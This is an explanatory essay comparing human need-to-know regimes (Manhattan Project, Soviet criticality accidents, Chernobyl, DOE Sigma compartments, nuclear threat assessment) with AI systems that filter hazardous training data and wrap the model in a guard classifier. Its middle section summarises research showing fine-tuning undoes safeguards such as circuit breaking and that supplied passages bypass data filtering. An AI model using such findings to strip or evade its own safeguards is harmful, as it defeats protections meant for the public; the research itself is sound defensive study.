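# Need-to-know precedents for AI guard systems: keeping hazard detection apart from general capability

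## Knowing how to recognise a hazard and knowing how to cause it

Under the need-to-know rule, people cleared to handle secrets see only those their job requires. Weapons programmes, export-licensing offices and intelligence agencies have followed this rule for decades, and it tends to leave a small group able to spot a danger while most of the workforce remains uninformed. Some AI developers now divide their systems in a similar way. They remove hazardous material from a general-purpose model's training text, then place a second model around it that can still recognise dangerous requests. Because these AI arrangements are new, most of the evidence on how such a split holds up over time comes from the human ones, which have a long record of thefts, staffing problems and accidents.

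### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

A hospital follows similar rules for patient records. Before a nurse starts work, the hospital checks her identity, references and criminal record. This check corresponds to a *clearance*, an official finding that a person is fit to hold secrets up to a given level. Need-to-know then limits her to the records of patients on her own ward. The psychiatric unit keeps a separate list of people who may read its notes. A nurse who is not on that list cannot read them, even if she has a spotless record and twenty years' service, and the hospital can refuse her without suspecting her of anything. The notes are like a *compartment*, a body of secrets with its own access list that applies in addition to clearance.

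United States rules follow the same pattern. A person may see classified information if officials have found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need that particular information for an authorised government task. An agency must establish the need before it starts the clearance procedure. Compartments restrict access further. Only a few senior officials may create one, normally after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary checks for its classification level do not protect it well enough. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small. For data on nuclear weapons, *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) lists two requirements, an appropriate clearance and a verified need to know the specific information.

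Agencies also have to decide which facts are secret. They record these decisions in a *classification guide*, which lists the secret facts on a subject and the classification level of each. The guide is often secret itself because it gathers those facts in one place. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, employees known as derivative classifiers compare new documents with the guides. Sinkula notes that they are almost always senior staff with expertise in a relevant physical science or branch of engineering. They are a *vetted group*, the few people an institution allows to hold the hazard knowledge used for detection.

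Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that in June 2026 the Trump administration directed several agencies, including the National Security Agency, to develop a classified process for measuring the cyberattack abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer without cleared staff might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning what the threshold was.

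### Where recognition and production overlap

A shop cashier can learn in a few minutes to spot most forged banknotes by tilting the note to see whether the hologram shifts and feeling for raised print. This is *recognition knowledge*, what someone must know to tell that something is hazardous or, in this case, false. Printing a passable forgery takes the right paper, inks and plates and a lot of skill. Knowing how to do it is *production knowledge*, what someone must know to make or cause the hazard, and the cashier has almost none of it. A hologram that doesn't shift is an *indicator*, an observable sign that people can share without the reasons behind it. The smell that suppliers add to household gas is another indicator. A tenant who notices it can open a window, leave and call for help without knowing any chemistry.

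Two rates describe how well a detector performs. The *detection rate* is the share of hazardous items it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. A cashier who refuses every worn banknote will catch nearly all the forgeries but also turn away many genuine notes. To do better on very good fakes, the central bank needs an examiner who has studied how forgers make their plates, and after some years that examiner could probably teach a forger something. Recognising a hazard and producing it require very different knowledge when the hazard looks unlike the harmless things around it. The knowledge overlaps more as the resemblance grows and as false alarms do more harm.

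The overlap between knowing how to recognise a hazard and knowing how to cause it varies by hazard. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives examples from several fields in its review of protective measures. In biology, the same material on sequences and pathogens that lets a model help with vaccines could help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Computer security is a harder case still, because a defender who can locate a flaw in a program has already found what an attacker is looking for. In the Forum's chemistry example, a model might assist a harmful synthesis by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques. Neither body of knowledge is a problem by itself, so a detector that looks for forbidden facts would find nothing.

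Classification officials faced this problem long before AI developers did. Under the principle of association, as Sinkula explains it, two unclassified facts can become classified when combined in a specific way. Under the principle of compilation, a large collection of harmless items can become secret because of how they are selected or arranged, or how complete the collection is. A reviewer therefore has to know what the pieces reveal together, which is closer to knowing how to produce the hazard than any list of forbidden words is.

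Using the ability to recognise a hazard can also leak information. Department of Energy policy forbids staff to comment to uncleared people on the accuracy of classified information that has appeared in print, whether to confirm or deny it. The public may already have the information, but not an expert's judgement of which published claims are right.

### The filtered generator and its guard

The AI version of the split separates a generator from a guard. The *generator* is the general-purpose model that answers users. If the developer removes documents about a chosen hazard from the training data, a generator trained on the rest is a *filtered generator*. The *guard* is a separate classifier that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks hazardous ones. A user's request goes to the guard first. If it passes, the generator writes an answer, which the guard can also read, in some systems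 while the generator is still writing. The Frontier Model Forum's review lists several responses to a flag, including blocking or altering the answer, ending the session, calling in a human reviewer and, in severe cases, going to the police.

A guard may be a general language model with a short instruction to judge text, or a model trained for the purpose. Developers also use linear probes, small classifiers that read the generator's internal activations. Probes take less compute, but they may suit this arrangement poorly, because filtering aims to leave the generator with little knowledge of the hazard for a probe to detect.

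O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this sort and described it in detail in *Deep Ignorance*. Several large developers had already mentioned filtering their training data, but the team found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. The team worked on biology, using what it calls proxy knowledge, meaning facts closely related to the biology of weapons but harmless enough to test in public.

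They started from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had collected as examples. A large language model extracted technical terms unlikely to occur in ordinary writing from 15,231 of these papers, then checked each term again for its relevance to biological risk. The team kept the terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in the expert-chosen papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178. Any training document containing two or more of these terms goes to a second stage. The rest, about 92% of the main training set, pass without further checks.

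The second stage is a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text contains the unwanted knowledge. Journal papers alone would have made a narrow training set, so the team had another model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles, and added web pages that a large model had labelled. Building and running both stages took at most 0.83% of the computation used to train the generator, not counting the keyword search, which needs very little.

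The filter has a second stage because the blocklist alone flags many harmless papers. On a test set of the expert-chosen papers, harmless papers (most of them also biology) and rewritten versions of both, the blocklist detected 98% of the target class. Only 58% of what it flagged belonged to that class, which works out to a false-positive rate of about 53%. The classifier corrects some of these errors. In the final stage of training, where the team concentrated scientific text, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 4.96%.

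The team then trained generators of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on filtered and unfiltered data, and tested them on questions about the proxy facts. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the public test, so O'Brien and colleagues discarded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the choices alone. They also added a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

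| Training data | Documents removed, main stage / final stage | Proxy test, multiple choice | Proxy test, answers rated separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 8.4% / 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in the final stage | 8.4% / 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered generators scored at about chance on the harder format. They scored some way above chance on multiple choice, but the researchers suspect that part of this is skill at the format rather than knowledge of biology.

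The more striking result is that the filtered generators resisted tampering. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further (fine-tune it), and this usually undoes safeguards added after the main training within a few hundred steps. The filtered generators had still not learned most of the proxy material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the subject the filter had removed. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, a leading rival safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but it did not change the filtered generators' scores on the proxy tests.

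O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that someone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the real obstacle to be getting good text to train on, and point out that making the benchmark and its document sets cost over $200,000. The protection therefore depends on hazardous text staying scarce, and they leave open how the effort of collecting such text relates to the harm it could do. Their generators were also small and handled only text, and the team did not train them to compete with other models of their size. The tests measured factual recall rather than the ability to carry out a dangerous project. These August 2025 results on research models may not carry over unchanged to commercial systems many times larger.

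Filtering the training data, however carefully, also fails to stop a generator from using hazardous information supplied later. When the researchers gave a filtered generator a passage containing the answer, it used the passage well, so a generator that can search the web can find and use what the filter removed. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences the team tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The guard is meant to cover this gap, and the Frontier Model Forum likewise advises developers to combine filtering with other measures.

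O'Brien and colleagues see a use for the same weakness when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The developer could connect its filtered generator to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. This comes close to need-to-know for machines, as do models that hold such knowledge in a removable module.

Filtering training data seems to suit some hazards better than others. Other groups that filtered out toxic writing found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep out precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, while a general tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost anywhere in the data. If they are right, filtering works best at separating the ability to recognise a hazard from the ability to cause it when the hazard depends on specialised facts in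 a limited literature. Computer security looks like a poor candidate because useful and dangerous knowledge appear in the same ordinary code.

The recognition knowledge still exists. Building the filter required experts to choose the papers, an unfiltered language model to read them and a large labelled collection to learn from. Much of the filter's content is innocuous. A published sample of the blocklist includes "bioinformatics" and "firefly luciferase", and a crude filter can rely on such words if its owner accepts discarding a lot of harmless biology. Finer sorting depends on the labelled examples. The team released its models and code but withheld its filtered pretraining dataset "in an abundance of caution", since it would show readers which documents the filter had singled out.

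A developer who adopts this arrangement concentrates hazard knowledge in the filter, the guard and the documents behind them, and has to ask who could steal or leak it. The developer must also find staff for the detecting group who know enough to judge hard cases and can be trusted with what they know. The generator, which is outside that group, cannot warn a user about a danger it never learned of. Wartime workers at Oak Ridge, the American uranium works in Tennessee, were in the same position, because they handled material whose danger nobody had explained to them.

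## Oak Ridge and Chernobyl: workers who were not told of the danger

During the Second World War, the only task of the Oak Ridge plants in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, was to separate uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the much more common uranium-238. Scientists at Los Alamos designed the bomb, and the Army, which oversaw both sites, wanted all knowledge of it to stay there. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a memoir of his time there as a junior physicist, Richard Feynman recalls that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be. The people under them did not know what the work was for.

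### Segrè's question and Feynman's briefing

The policy first caused trouble when Oak Ridge staff had to measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained. Los Alamos sent them instructions, but they never got it right. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, said he would have to go and watch them. The Army refused at first, then let him go. At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, a solution of uranium nitrate in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified, and they saw no reason not to. "Won't it explode?" he asked. They had not known that it could. According to Feynman, the Army responded that nobody should have let any information through, because now the staff were upset.

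The Army had considered the danger. Its officers knew how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had worked out that the plant would never hold that much, but they did not account for the effect of water. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. With enough material close together, the reaction keeps itself going, a point physicists call criticality. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so a uranium solution can go critical with a small fraction of the material a bomb needs. In a tank, this produces a burst of radiation that can kill people standing nearby.

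J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè by telegram to inspect the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together. One group studied solutions, and the other, Feynman's, studied dry powder in boxes. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found things worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes just behind the wall in the next room. Staff could easily reduce the danger by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and moving the boxes further apart.

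Before the meeting, a lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to tell the staff what to do to stay safe without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman answered that the staff could not possibly obey a set of rules unless they understood the reasons, and that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were fully informed. Oppenheimer had given him the second point to use if the technically able people were missing from the meeting. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed.

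Staff at Oak Ridge then set up small groups to make their own calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plant. When Feynman returned some months later, they showed him blueprints for a building designed so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. He could not read the drawings, so he pointed to a symbol to find out whether it meant a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings and told him he was right. They could find the fault themselves because they now knew what they were trying to prevent, though Feynman tells this as a story about his luck.

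He makes a similar claim about a team at Los Alamos that ran calculations on punched-card machines. The Army had picked these young men from high schools for their engineering ability and told them nothing about the numbers they were processing. They solved three problems in nine months. Then Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, and they solved nine in three months, working nights without supervision and inventing better methods. Feynman credits the explanation alone, but some of the ninefold gain must have come from two other changes in his own account. He had replaced a boss who became so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone, and the team later learned to run two or three problems at once.

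### How far other records bear him out

The exchange with the colonel rests on Feynman's word. He was speaking from memory, and he enjoyed a good story, such as the one in the same memoir about opening a declassification officer's filing cabinets on a guess. The Department of Energy's official biography, *Richard Feynman*, covers his calculations and practical jokes but not the trip to Oak Ridge. *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge From Nuclear Disaster*, from the local tourism site Explore Oak Ridge, dates the visit to 1944 and places it at Y-12, one of the uranium plants, but it is a weak source and may simply retell Feynman's account.

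The setting has better support. William Wilcox, a chemist who worked at Y-12 from 1943, took a job on a secret project without knowing where it was, and his colleagues referred to uranium only as "Tuballoy", according to the introduction to *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2005), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* describes a research group that Dixon Callihan set up in late 1945 to work out safe quantities for another Oak Ridge plant. The group was formed too late to be one of those Feynman mentions, but it shows that Oak Ridge was doing its own calculations of this kind soon afterwards.

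*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a study by American and Russian specialists that Los Alamos published, describes 22 accidents in plants that process nuclear material. In 21 of them the material was in a solution or slurry, so Segrè was right to worry about the green liquid. The review contradicts Feynman on one point, his claim that the plant "would have blown up". The 22 accidents killed nine people by radiation, but none damaged any equipment.

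### Accidents with and without the knowledge

By 1958 Oak Ridge openly recognized the danger of criticality. Its Y-12 plant had criticality alarms and an evacuation plan, and it kept uranium solution in vessels too narrow to go critical. On 16 June two operators in one wing were checking three of these vessels for leaks after a stock-take, by filling them with water and then draining it into an ordinary 55-gallon drum. Another wing had already restarted, and uranium solution had been seeping from it through a valve into one of the vessels since the early hours. A night supervisor had twice found solution in a nearby pipe and closed a different valve. Accounts conflict on whether he told the man who relieved him, and there was no mention of the solution in the log.

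When the operators opened the drain, the uranium solution ran into the drum ahead of the water, and the drum was wide enough for the solution to go critical. One operator stood by the drum to watch for anything unusual. He had six years' experience with uranium, but for about a quarter of an hour he did not notice yellow liquid pouring in, and McLaughlin and colleagues cannot say why. He saw fumes and stepped back, and a few seconds later there was a blue flash. Eight people received significant doses, the highest of which was 461 rem, enough to be fatal in some cases. All eight seem to have survived the immediate effects, and five were alive 29 years later. The reviewers think the prompt evacuation saved at least one life.

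Feynman's remedy was in place and did not prevent the accident. The operators lacked information about that particular morning, which knowledge of neutron physics would not have supplied. They were more like the commanders at Pearl Harbor, who did not see the decrypted messages, than the wartime workers with their green liquid. But everyone got out of the building because people at the plant knew about criticality.

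Operators at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium works, had no such help. In March 1953 two of them moved plutonium solution into a vessel without knowing it already held some. The solution foamed, gave off gas violently and grew hot. Neither man had any training in criticality, and the building had no alarm. They pumped the solution back, diluted it, divided it between two other vessels and carried on with their shift without reporting anything. Two days later one of them fell ill, and doctors amputated both his legs.

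The Mayak rules were sound but limited. Three of the seven vessels in the cell were to stay empty, so that neutrons from one full vessel would have less effect on the next, and no vessel was to hold more than 500 grams of plutonium. Staff were breaking both rules before the accident. The plant was short of storage and had recently added eight more vessels in the corridor, and someone who knew nothing about neutrons would have seen an empty vessel as unused storage.

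In April 1957 a nuclear chain reaction at Mayak fatally injured an operator who had followed the rules. Each batch he processed contained less than the limit of 800 grams of enriched uranium. But two months earlier, to save time and reduce contamination, the plant had stopped cleaning the vessels mechanically and begun rinsing them with acid, and a uranium crust slowly built up inside one of them. No rule limited the total amount of uranium in a vessel, nobody tracked it, and the inside was hard to inspect. Investigators later recovered 3.06 kilograms. Training might not have saved the operator, who felt ill within seconds of seeing the filter cloth bulge. But the reaction went on for about ten minutes, and five other people in the room received doses of around 300 rad or more while nobody recognised what was happening.

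Experts have had fatal accidents too. In January 1958 Mayak's specialists in criticality experiments grew tired of draining a test vessel bottle by bottle, as their procedure required, so they unbolted it and lifted it to pour out the rest. Moving the vessel changed the shape of the liquid, and their bodies reflected neutrons back into it. Together these effects started a chain reaction while they were holding the vessel. Three of the four died within a week. McLaughlin and colleagues note that even this team did not appreciate how much a change of shape could matter.

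Los Alamos had already lost two of its own experts to criticality accidents, in 1945 and 1946. *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) describes both in the form of a modern incident report. In May 1946 Louis Slotin offered, on the spur of the moment, to show a colleague how to bring a plutonium core close to criticality by hand, saying he could do it in about two minutes. Another physicist in the room joked that in that case he would leave. Slotin's hand or tool slipped, and he died of the radiation. Malenfant thought familiarity had led to contempt for the hazard. He puts operators' experience and diligence ahead of any procedure and warns against treating rules as an end in themselves, but he also wants safety mechanisms that work even when operators fail.

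Callihan, the Oak Ridge researcher, had learned this hand technique from Slotin only weeks before the accident. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the experience led him to design a laboratory with a shield and remote controls. In 1968, a solution accidentally went critical in a later Oak Ridge laboratory built on the same principle, and nobody received a measurable dose.

### The shutdown system at Chernobyl

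On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine destroyed its fourth reactor during a test of a turbogenerator. Soviet officials at first blamed the operators almost entirely. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), largely accepted this account in 1986. It revised its view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, after learning more about the reactor's design.

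Operators control a reactor of this type by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core and raising them out of it. To make each rod more effective, the designers hung a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water, below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the channel, and the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. Lowering a rod all the way took 18 seconds. This hardly mattered when only a few rods were raised, but on the night of the accident the operators had raised almost all of them.

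Specialists measured the effect in 1983 while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA panel reprinted, found that specialists had also measured it that winter in the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The chief design engineer informed the other plants, promised to change the design, and recommended limits on how many rods operators could fully withdraw. He never made the changes, and the plants never adopted the limits. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise, and the matter was forgotten. The panel notes that those conditions appeared "in almost every detail" before the accident.

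In this account, nobody decided to keep the rod defect from the control room, so it is a case of neglect more than of need-to-know. A 1975 accident at Leningrad is closer to Oak Ridge. A reactor of the same type released radioactivity, and officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. Specialists who studied the accident saw that the design was at fault, but the Soviet commission says that the people in charge of running such plants were never told the real causes.

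The operators were required to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but they thought this was to let them even out the power across a very large reactor. They did not know that as this margin fell, steam bubbles in the cooling water sped up the reaction more strongly, which made more heat and more steam. Apparently they also did not know that the positions of the rods mattered as well as their number. A crew could satisfy the rule with the rods in positions from which they could not stop the reactor quickly. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. During the critical part of the test the margin was below the limit, and the panel thinks the operator probably did not know its value.

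It is hard to say how much the missing knowledge contributed to the disaster. The panel calls lowering the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but says nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International gives a rival view, that slowing pumps and slightly warmer water started the boiling that caused it. INSAG-7 puts most weight on the physical characteristics that made the reactor unstable. Two of the nine broader problems it lists are about knowledge, namely the poor exchange of safety information and the operators' inadequate understanding of their plant. The panel still judged some of the operators' actions harshly. When the operators could not reach the power level planned for the test, they changed the plan on the spot and ran the test at less than a third of that level. Their rod positions would have weakened the emergency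 shutdown even if the rods had been well designed.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, did not think that explaining the danger to operators would have solved the problem. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, he remarks that operators told about the reactor's destructive feedback would at least have known why they died. He argues that it would have been better to build the reactor to its own safety standards, and to forbid running it if it could explode under conditions that operators could not avoid. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the panel largely agreed with him on this point, since it faulted a reactor whose safety depended on quick and correct action by its staff.

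### Why rules without reasons fail, and when reasons are not enough

Feynman's reply to the colonel applies to safety rules in general. A safety rule forbids what would be dangerous in the situations its writer imagined. Plants then change, sometimes for good reasons such as cleaner vessels or more storage, and the workers there see the change first. If they know what the rule is for, they may notice that it no longer fits. Otherwise they can follow it exactly and still have an accident, as the operator at Mayak did in 1957, or drop it when it looks pointless.

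The argument is weaker where engineers can remove the danger altogether. Solution in a narrow enough pipe cannot go critical, so the pipe protects even a worker who knows nothing about neutrons. The Y-12 accident began when the solution flowed out of such pipes into a drum. Understanding the danger also gives people the confidence to depart from a procedure, as the Mayak specialists did when they lifted their vessel, and people who understand it still need current information.

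Briefing workers also carried a risk, which the colonel had to weigh, because anyone he briefed could talk. The fear was reasonable, since Feynman's friend Klaus Fuchs was leaking secrets from Los Alamos itself. But Oak Ridge staff needed only part of what Los Alamos knew. To work safely, they had to learn how neutrons behave in water and metal, but they did not need the bomb's design. Anyone building a bomb must also know how neutrons behave, but the colonel accepted that overlap because the plant could not run safely otherwise.

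### How far a filtered generator resembles these workers

A user might ask a filtered generator to rearrange a storeroom so that everything fits in half the space. If the containers stand apart for a reason that the developer has filtered out, the generator will treat the gaps as unused space, much as the Mayak operators may have viewed their empty vessels. It can then produce a plan that is neat but dangerous. Instructing it never to discuss the hazard would not help, because it cannot recognize when the hazard has come up.

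The generator, however, is missing a narrower range of knowledge than the Oak Ridge workers were. The Army kept nearly everything about the bomb from them, whereas a developer removes only the training documents that match a description of a particular hazard. The generator still learns about dangers that nobody listed. It is most vulnerable to an unlisted danger that only someone with the removed background knowledge would recognise.

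The larger difference is that the guard reads every exchange. Oak Ridge had no physicist beside every vat, and Segrè saw the green liquid only because he had come about something else. A guard with good recognition knowledge could check every conversation for hazards, but it has only the text. Segrè noticed a container that nobody had thought to mention, and Feynman found the second stack of boxes by walking round a wall. A user who does not know that what is in the next room matters will leave it out of the question, so the guard cannot flag it.

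Developers also design guards mainly to catch people who want to do harm, but an innocent user in danger needs a warning. A guard that only blocks the answer gives that user a prohibition without a reason, which is roughly what the colonel first wanted to give Oak Ridge. A developer could arrange for a warning instead, but would then have to decide, as the colonel did, how much to explain.

Giving hazard information to a generator is easier than giving it to a factory's workers. The colonel had to make one decision for the whole plant, but a developer can decide case by case, supplying the missing facts only to trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The developer must then judge who is asking, because the explanation that lets a generator warn a plant's safety officer would also help someone who wanted to cause the accident.

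## Improvised nuclear devices: the small group that holds the designs and judges the threats

An improvised nuclear device is a nuclear weapon that someone builds or alters outside a government programme. The people who might have to find and disable one need to know how it could work, but that knowledge would also help someone build one. The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, therefore limits the knowledge to a few people at a few sites and gives other agencies only what they need for their part of the job.

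### Sigma 20

On 5 August 2026 the Department of Energy approved two orders that set the current rules. *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (Order 457.1B) covers improvised devices, and *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (Order 452.8A) covers secret data on nuclear weapons in general. Within that data the department keeps compartments called *Sigmas*, each with its own access authorisation.

Sigma 20, the compartment for improvised devices, covers "crude, simple, or innovative" designs and concepts, along with the related ways of making or processing the parts. Extra protection for crude designs makes sense because a leaked one would probably help more people than a leaked refined one. A small group might manage to build a crude weapon, while a refined weapon takes a state's factories. Some improvised devices fall outside Sigma 20. The department draws the line in a separate classification guide, so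 outsiders can't tell from the order where it is.

The director of the Office of Nuclear Threat Science has the final say on whether weapon data belongs in Sigma 20. The director also chooses the sites where staff may do design work on improvised devices, approves projects for outside customers that use such designs, and makes the agreements under which other agencies handle the material. Putting these decisions in one office should keep them consistent, but it probably also makes mistakes harder to catch, because few people elsewhere see enough of the material to notice one.

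Staff must verify a recipient's authorisation and need to know before sending them Sigma data. They may not put it on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information up to the Secret level. Everyone on that network has a clearance, but very few have any reason to see a bomb design. The department's counterintelligence staff, who can use polygraph tests, watch for spies among those who do.

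The department also has to share some information on improvised devices with other agencies, and one stated aim of Order 457.1B is to do so at an appropriate level of classification. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd describe how a split of this kind works in the field. Both are officials of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons laboratories. NNSA trains and equips FBI teams in more than a dozen cities to disable nuclear devices. The agents send images of a device to the laboratories over a secure link, and weapons experts there advise them. The agents have to learn the tools, but most of the design knowledge can stay in the laboratories.

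The experts themselves cannot so neatly separate knowing how to recognise a device from knowing how to build one. NNSA's 2009 web page *Counterterrorism* describes a programme that studied the designs terrorists might use, the signs that instruments could detect, and the weaknesses that a team could use to disable the devices. Studying the signs and weaknesses depends on knowing the designs. The page also lists a long-term goal to "delay" the spread of design information, which suggests that NNSA did not expect to prevent it for ever.

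### Why compartments disappear

Sigma 20 is one of three Sigmas still in use. The department abolished ten others in 2011 and Sigma 18 in August 2026.

| Category | What it covers or covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma 14 | Ways to use a US weapon without authority, or to stop its authorised use | In use |
| Sigma 15 | The locks and other controls that prevent unauthorised use | In use |
| Sigma 20 | Crude, simple or innovative improvised devices | In use |
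| Sigma 18 | Complete designs and computer codes that would help a state copy a proven US weapon | Abolished 2026 |
| Sigmas 1 and 2 | Theory and complete design of thermonuclear and fission weapons | Abolished 2011 |
| Sigmas 3, 4 and 5 | Manufacture and use, test arrangements, production rates and stockpile numbers | Abolished 2011 |
| Sigmas 9 to 13 | General studies, materials processing, fusion research and directed-energy weapons | Abolished 2011 |

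The department did not explain in the order why it was ending Sigma 18. The most likely reason is that the compartment excluded almost no one who already had the right clearance. Complete designs and design codes are the daily work of a weapons laboratory, so nearly every designer there would have needed access, and the compartment would have added paperwork but little protection. The designs are still secret, and the department marks the most revealing ones as critical nuclear weapon design information, which many clearances do not cover.

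The ten older compartments may have ended the same way. Most of them followed the divisions of the weapons programme, such as theory, manufacture and testing. Staff move between those divisions and projects cross them, so the access lists probably grew until they overlapped. Sigmas 12 and 13 covered weapons that would channel the energy of a nuclear explosion in one direction. The United States studied these during the Cold War but never deployed them, and the compartments seem to have remained after the work ended. Most weapons staff don't need the information in any of the three remaining compartments. A person who makes warhead parts, for example, doesn't need to know how to defeat a warhead's locks or how an amateur might build a bomb.

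When the department abolishes a compartment, the old labels stay on the documents. Staff may read an unaltered document marked Sigma 1 without relabelling it, but before they send it anywhere, someone must check it for material that belongs in Sigmas 14, 15 or 20. That person has to know what Sigma 20 covers to find it under an older label. AI developers who sort text by hazard for a filter or a guard can expect a similar backlog each time they change their categories.

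### Judging a threat letter

The department's definition of an improvised nuclear device includes one that someone only claims will explode, so a letter can be enough to bring in the experts. In May 1974 the FBI received a letter demanding $200,000 and threatening to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston. *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) describes how William Chambers, a Los Alamos physicist, had to assemble a team to search the city. The scientists and their equipment landed at different airports, and nobody had brought the power drills they needed to fit radiation detectors into hired vans. The letter was a hoax. That November the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the department, made its Nevada office responsible for such threats, and the office set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST).

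Officials could not send a large team out for every letter, so they needed a way to decide which ones to believe. In 1977 the department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, paid for a project to develop a method. Lawrence Livermore, the other US laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, directed the technical work. Los Alamos, the Syracuse Research Corporation and the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, also took part. *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages*, an October 1985 report posted by The Black Vault, a website that republishes government documents, gives this history in its background section. The project's assessors judged whether a message was credible before anyone sent NEST, and their assessment gave the team its first guidance if it went.

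The published cases suggest how an assessment runs:

1. The FBI, which leads the investigation of threats inside the United States, receives the message and passes it on.
2. Weapons scientists read it to judge how much the writer understands about nuclear devices.
3. A specialist in psycholinguistics, the study of how language reflects a person's mind, looks for clues to who the writer is. Murray Miron of Syracuse University did this for NEST. Miron and Douglas (1979), in *Threat Analysis*, explained the method to readers of an FBI journal.
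4. Someone checks whatever can be checked, such as whether a plant is missing the material that the writer claims to have.
5. Officials use the combined judgement to decide whether to send NEST.

The technical knowledge of people who sent nuclear threats was a poor guide to what they possessed. In 1975 an extortionist demanded $30 million and said he had hidden a nuclear bomb in New York. He enclosed a drawing, and the scientists concluded that he knew a good deal of nuclear physics. The FBI left a fake ransom at the drop site, but nobody collected it and the writer was never heard from again. In 1979 the manager of a General Electric nuclear plant in North Carolina found a letter demanding $100,000, along with a vial of an unknown substance. Miron and the NEST scientists correctly inferred that the writer had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. He had also stolen more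 than 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, the grade that power stations use, which he could not have made into a bomb. The police found it in a nearby field after his arrest.

Richelson's book *Defusing Armageddon* lists 103 nuclear extortion threats between 1970 and 1993, according to a review by the Federation of American Scientists. For 1974 to 1996, Richelson counts more than 100 threats and incidents. About a dozen led to a NEST deployment, and he describes the rest as hoaxes. NEST did not find a nuclear bomb in any of the deployments that he or Tilden and Boyd describe. One deployment came in late 1975, after a writer who called himself "Fision" claimed to have hidden a device on Union Oil Company property in California. Searchers carried detectors in briefcases through the company's offices and found nothing. A court later convicted the writer.

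If none of the threats had a bomb behind it, these figures give a false-positive rate of roughly one in eight or nine, the share of threats for which the assessors sent out NEST. The true rate could be lower, since some of the dozen deployments may have been for other kinds of incident. The figures can't be used to estimate the detection rate, because the assessors never had a real bomb to detect. An assessor who dismissed every letter as a hoax would have been right about the bombs every time, though wrong about the stolen uranium.

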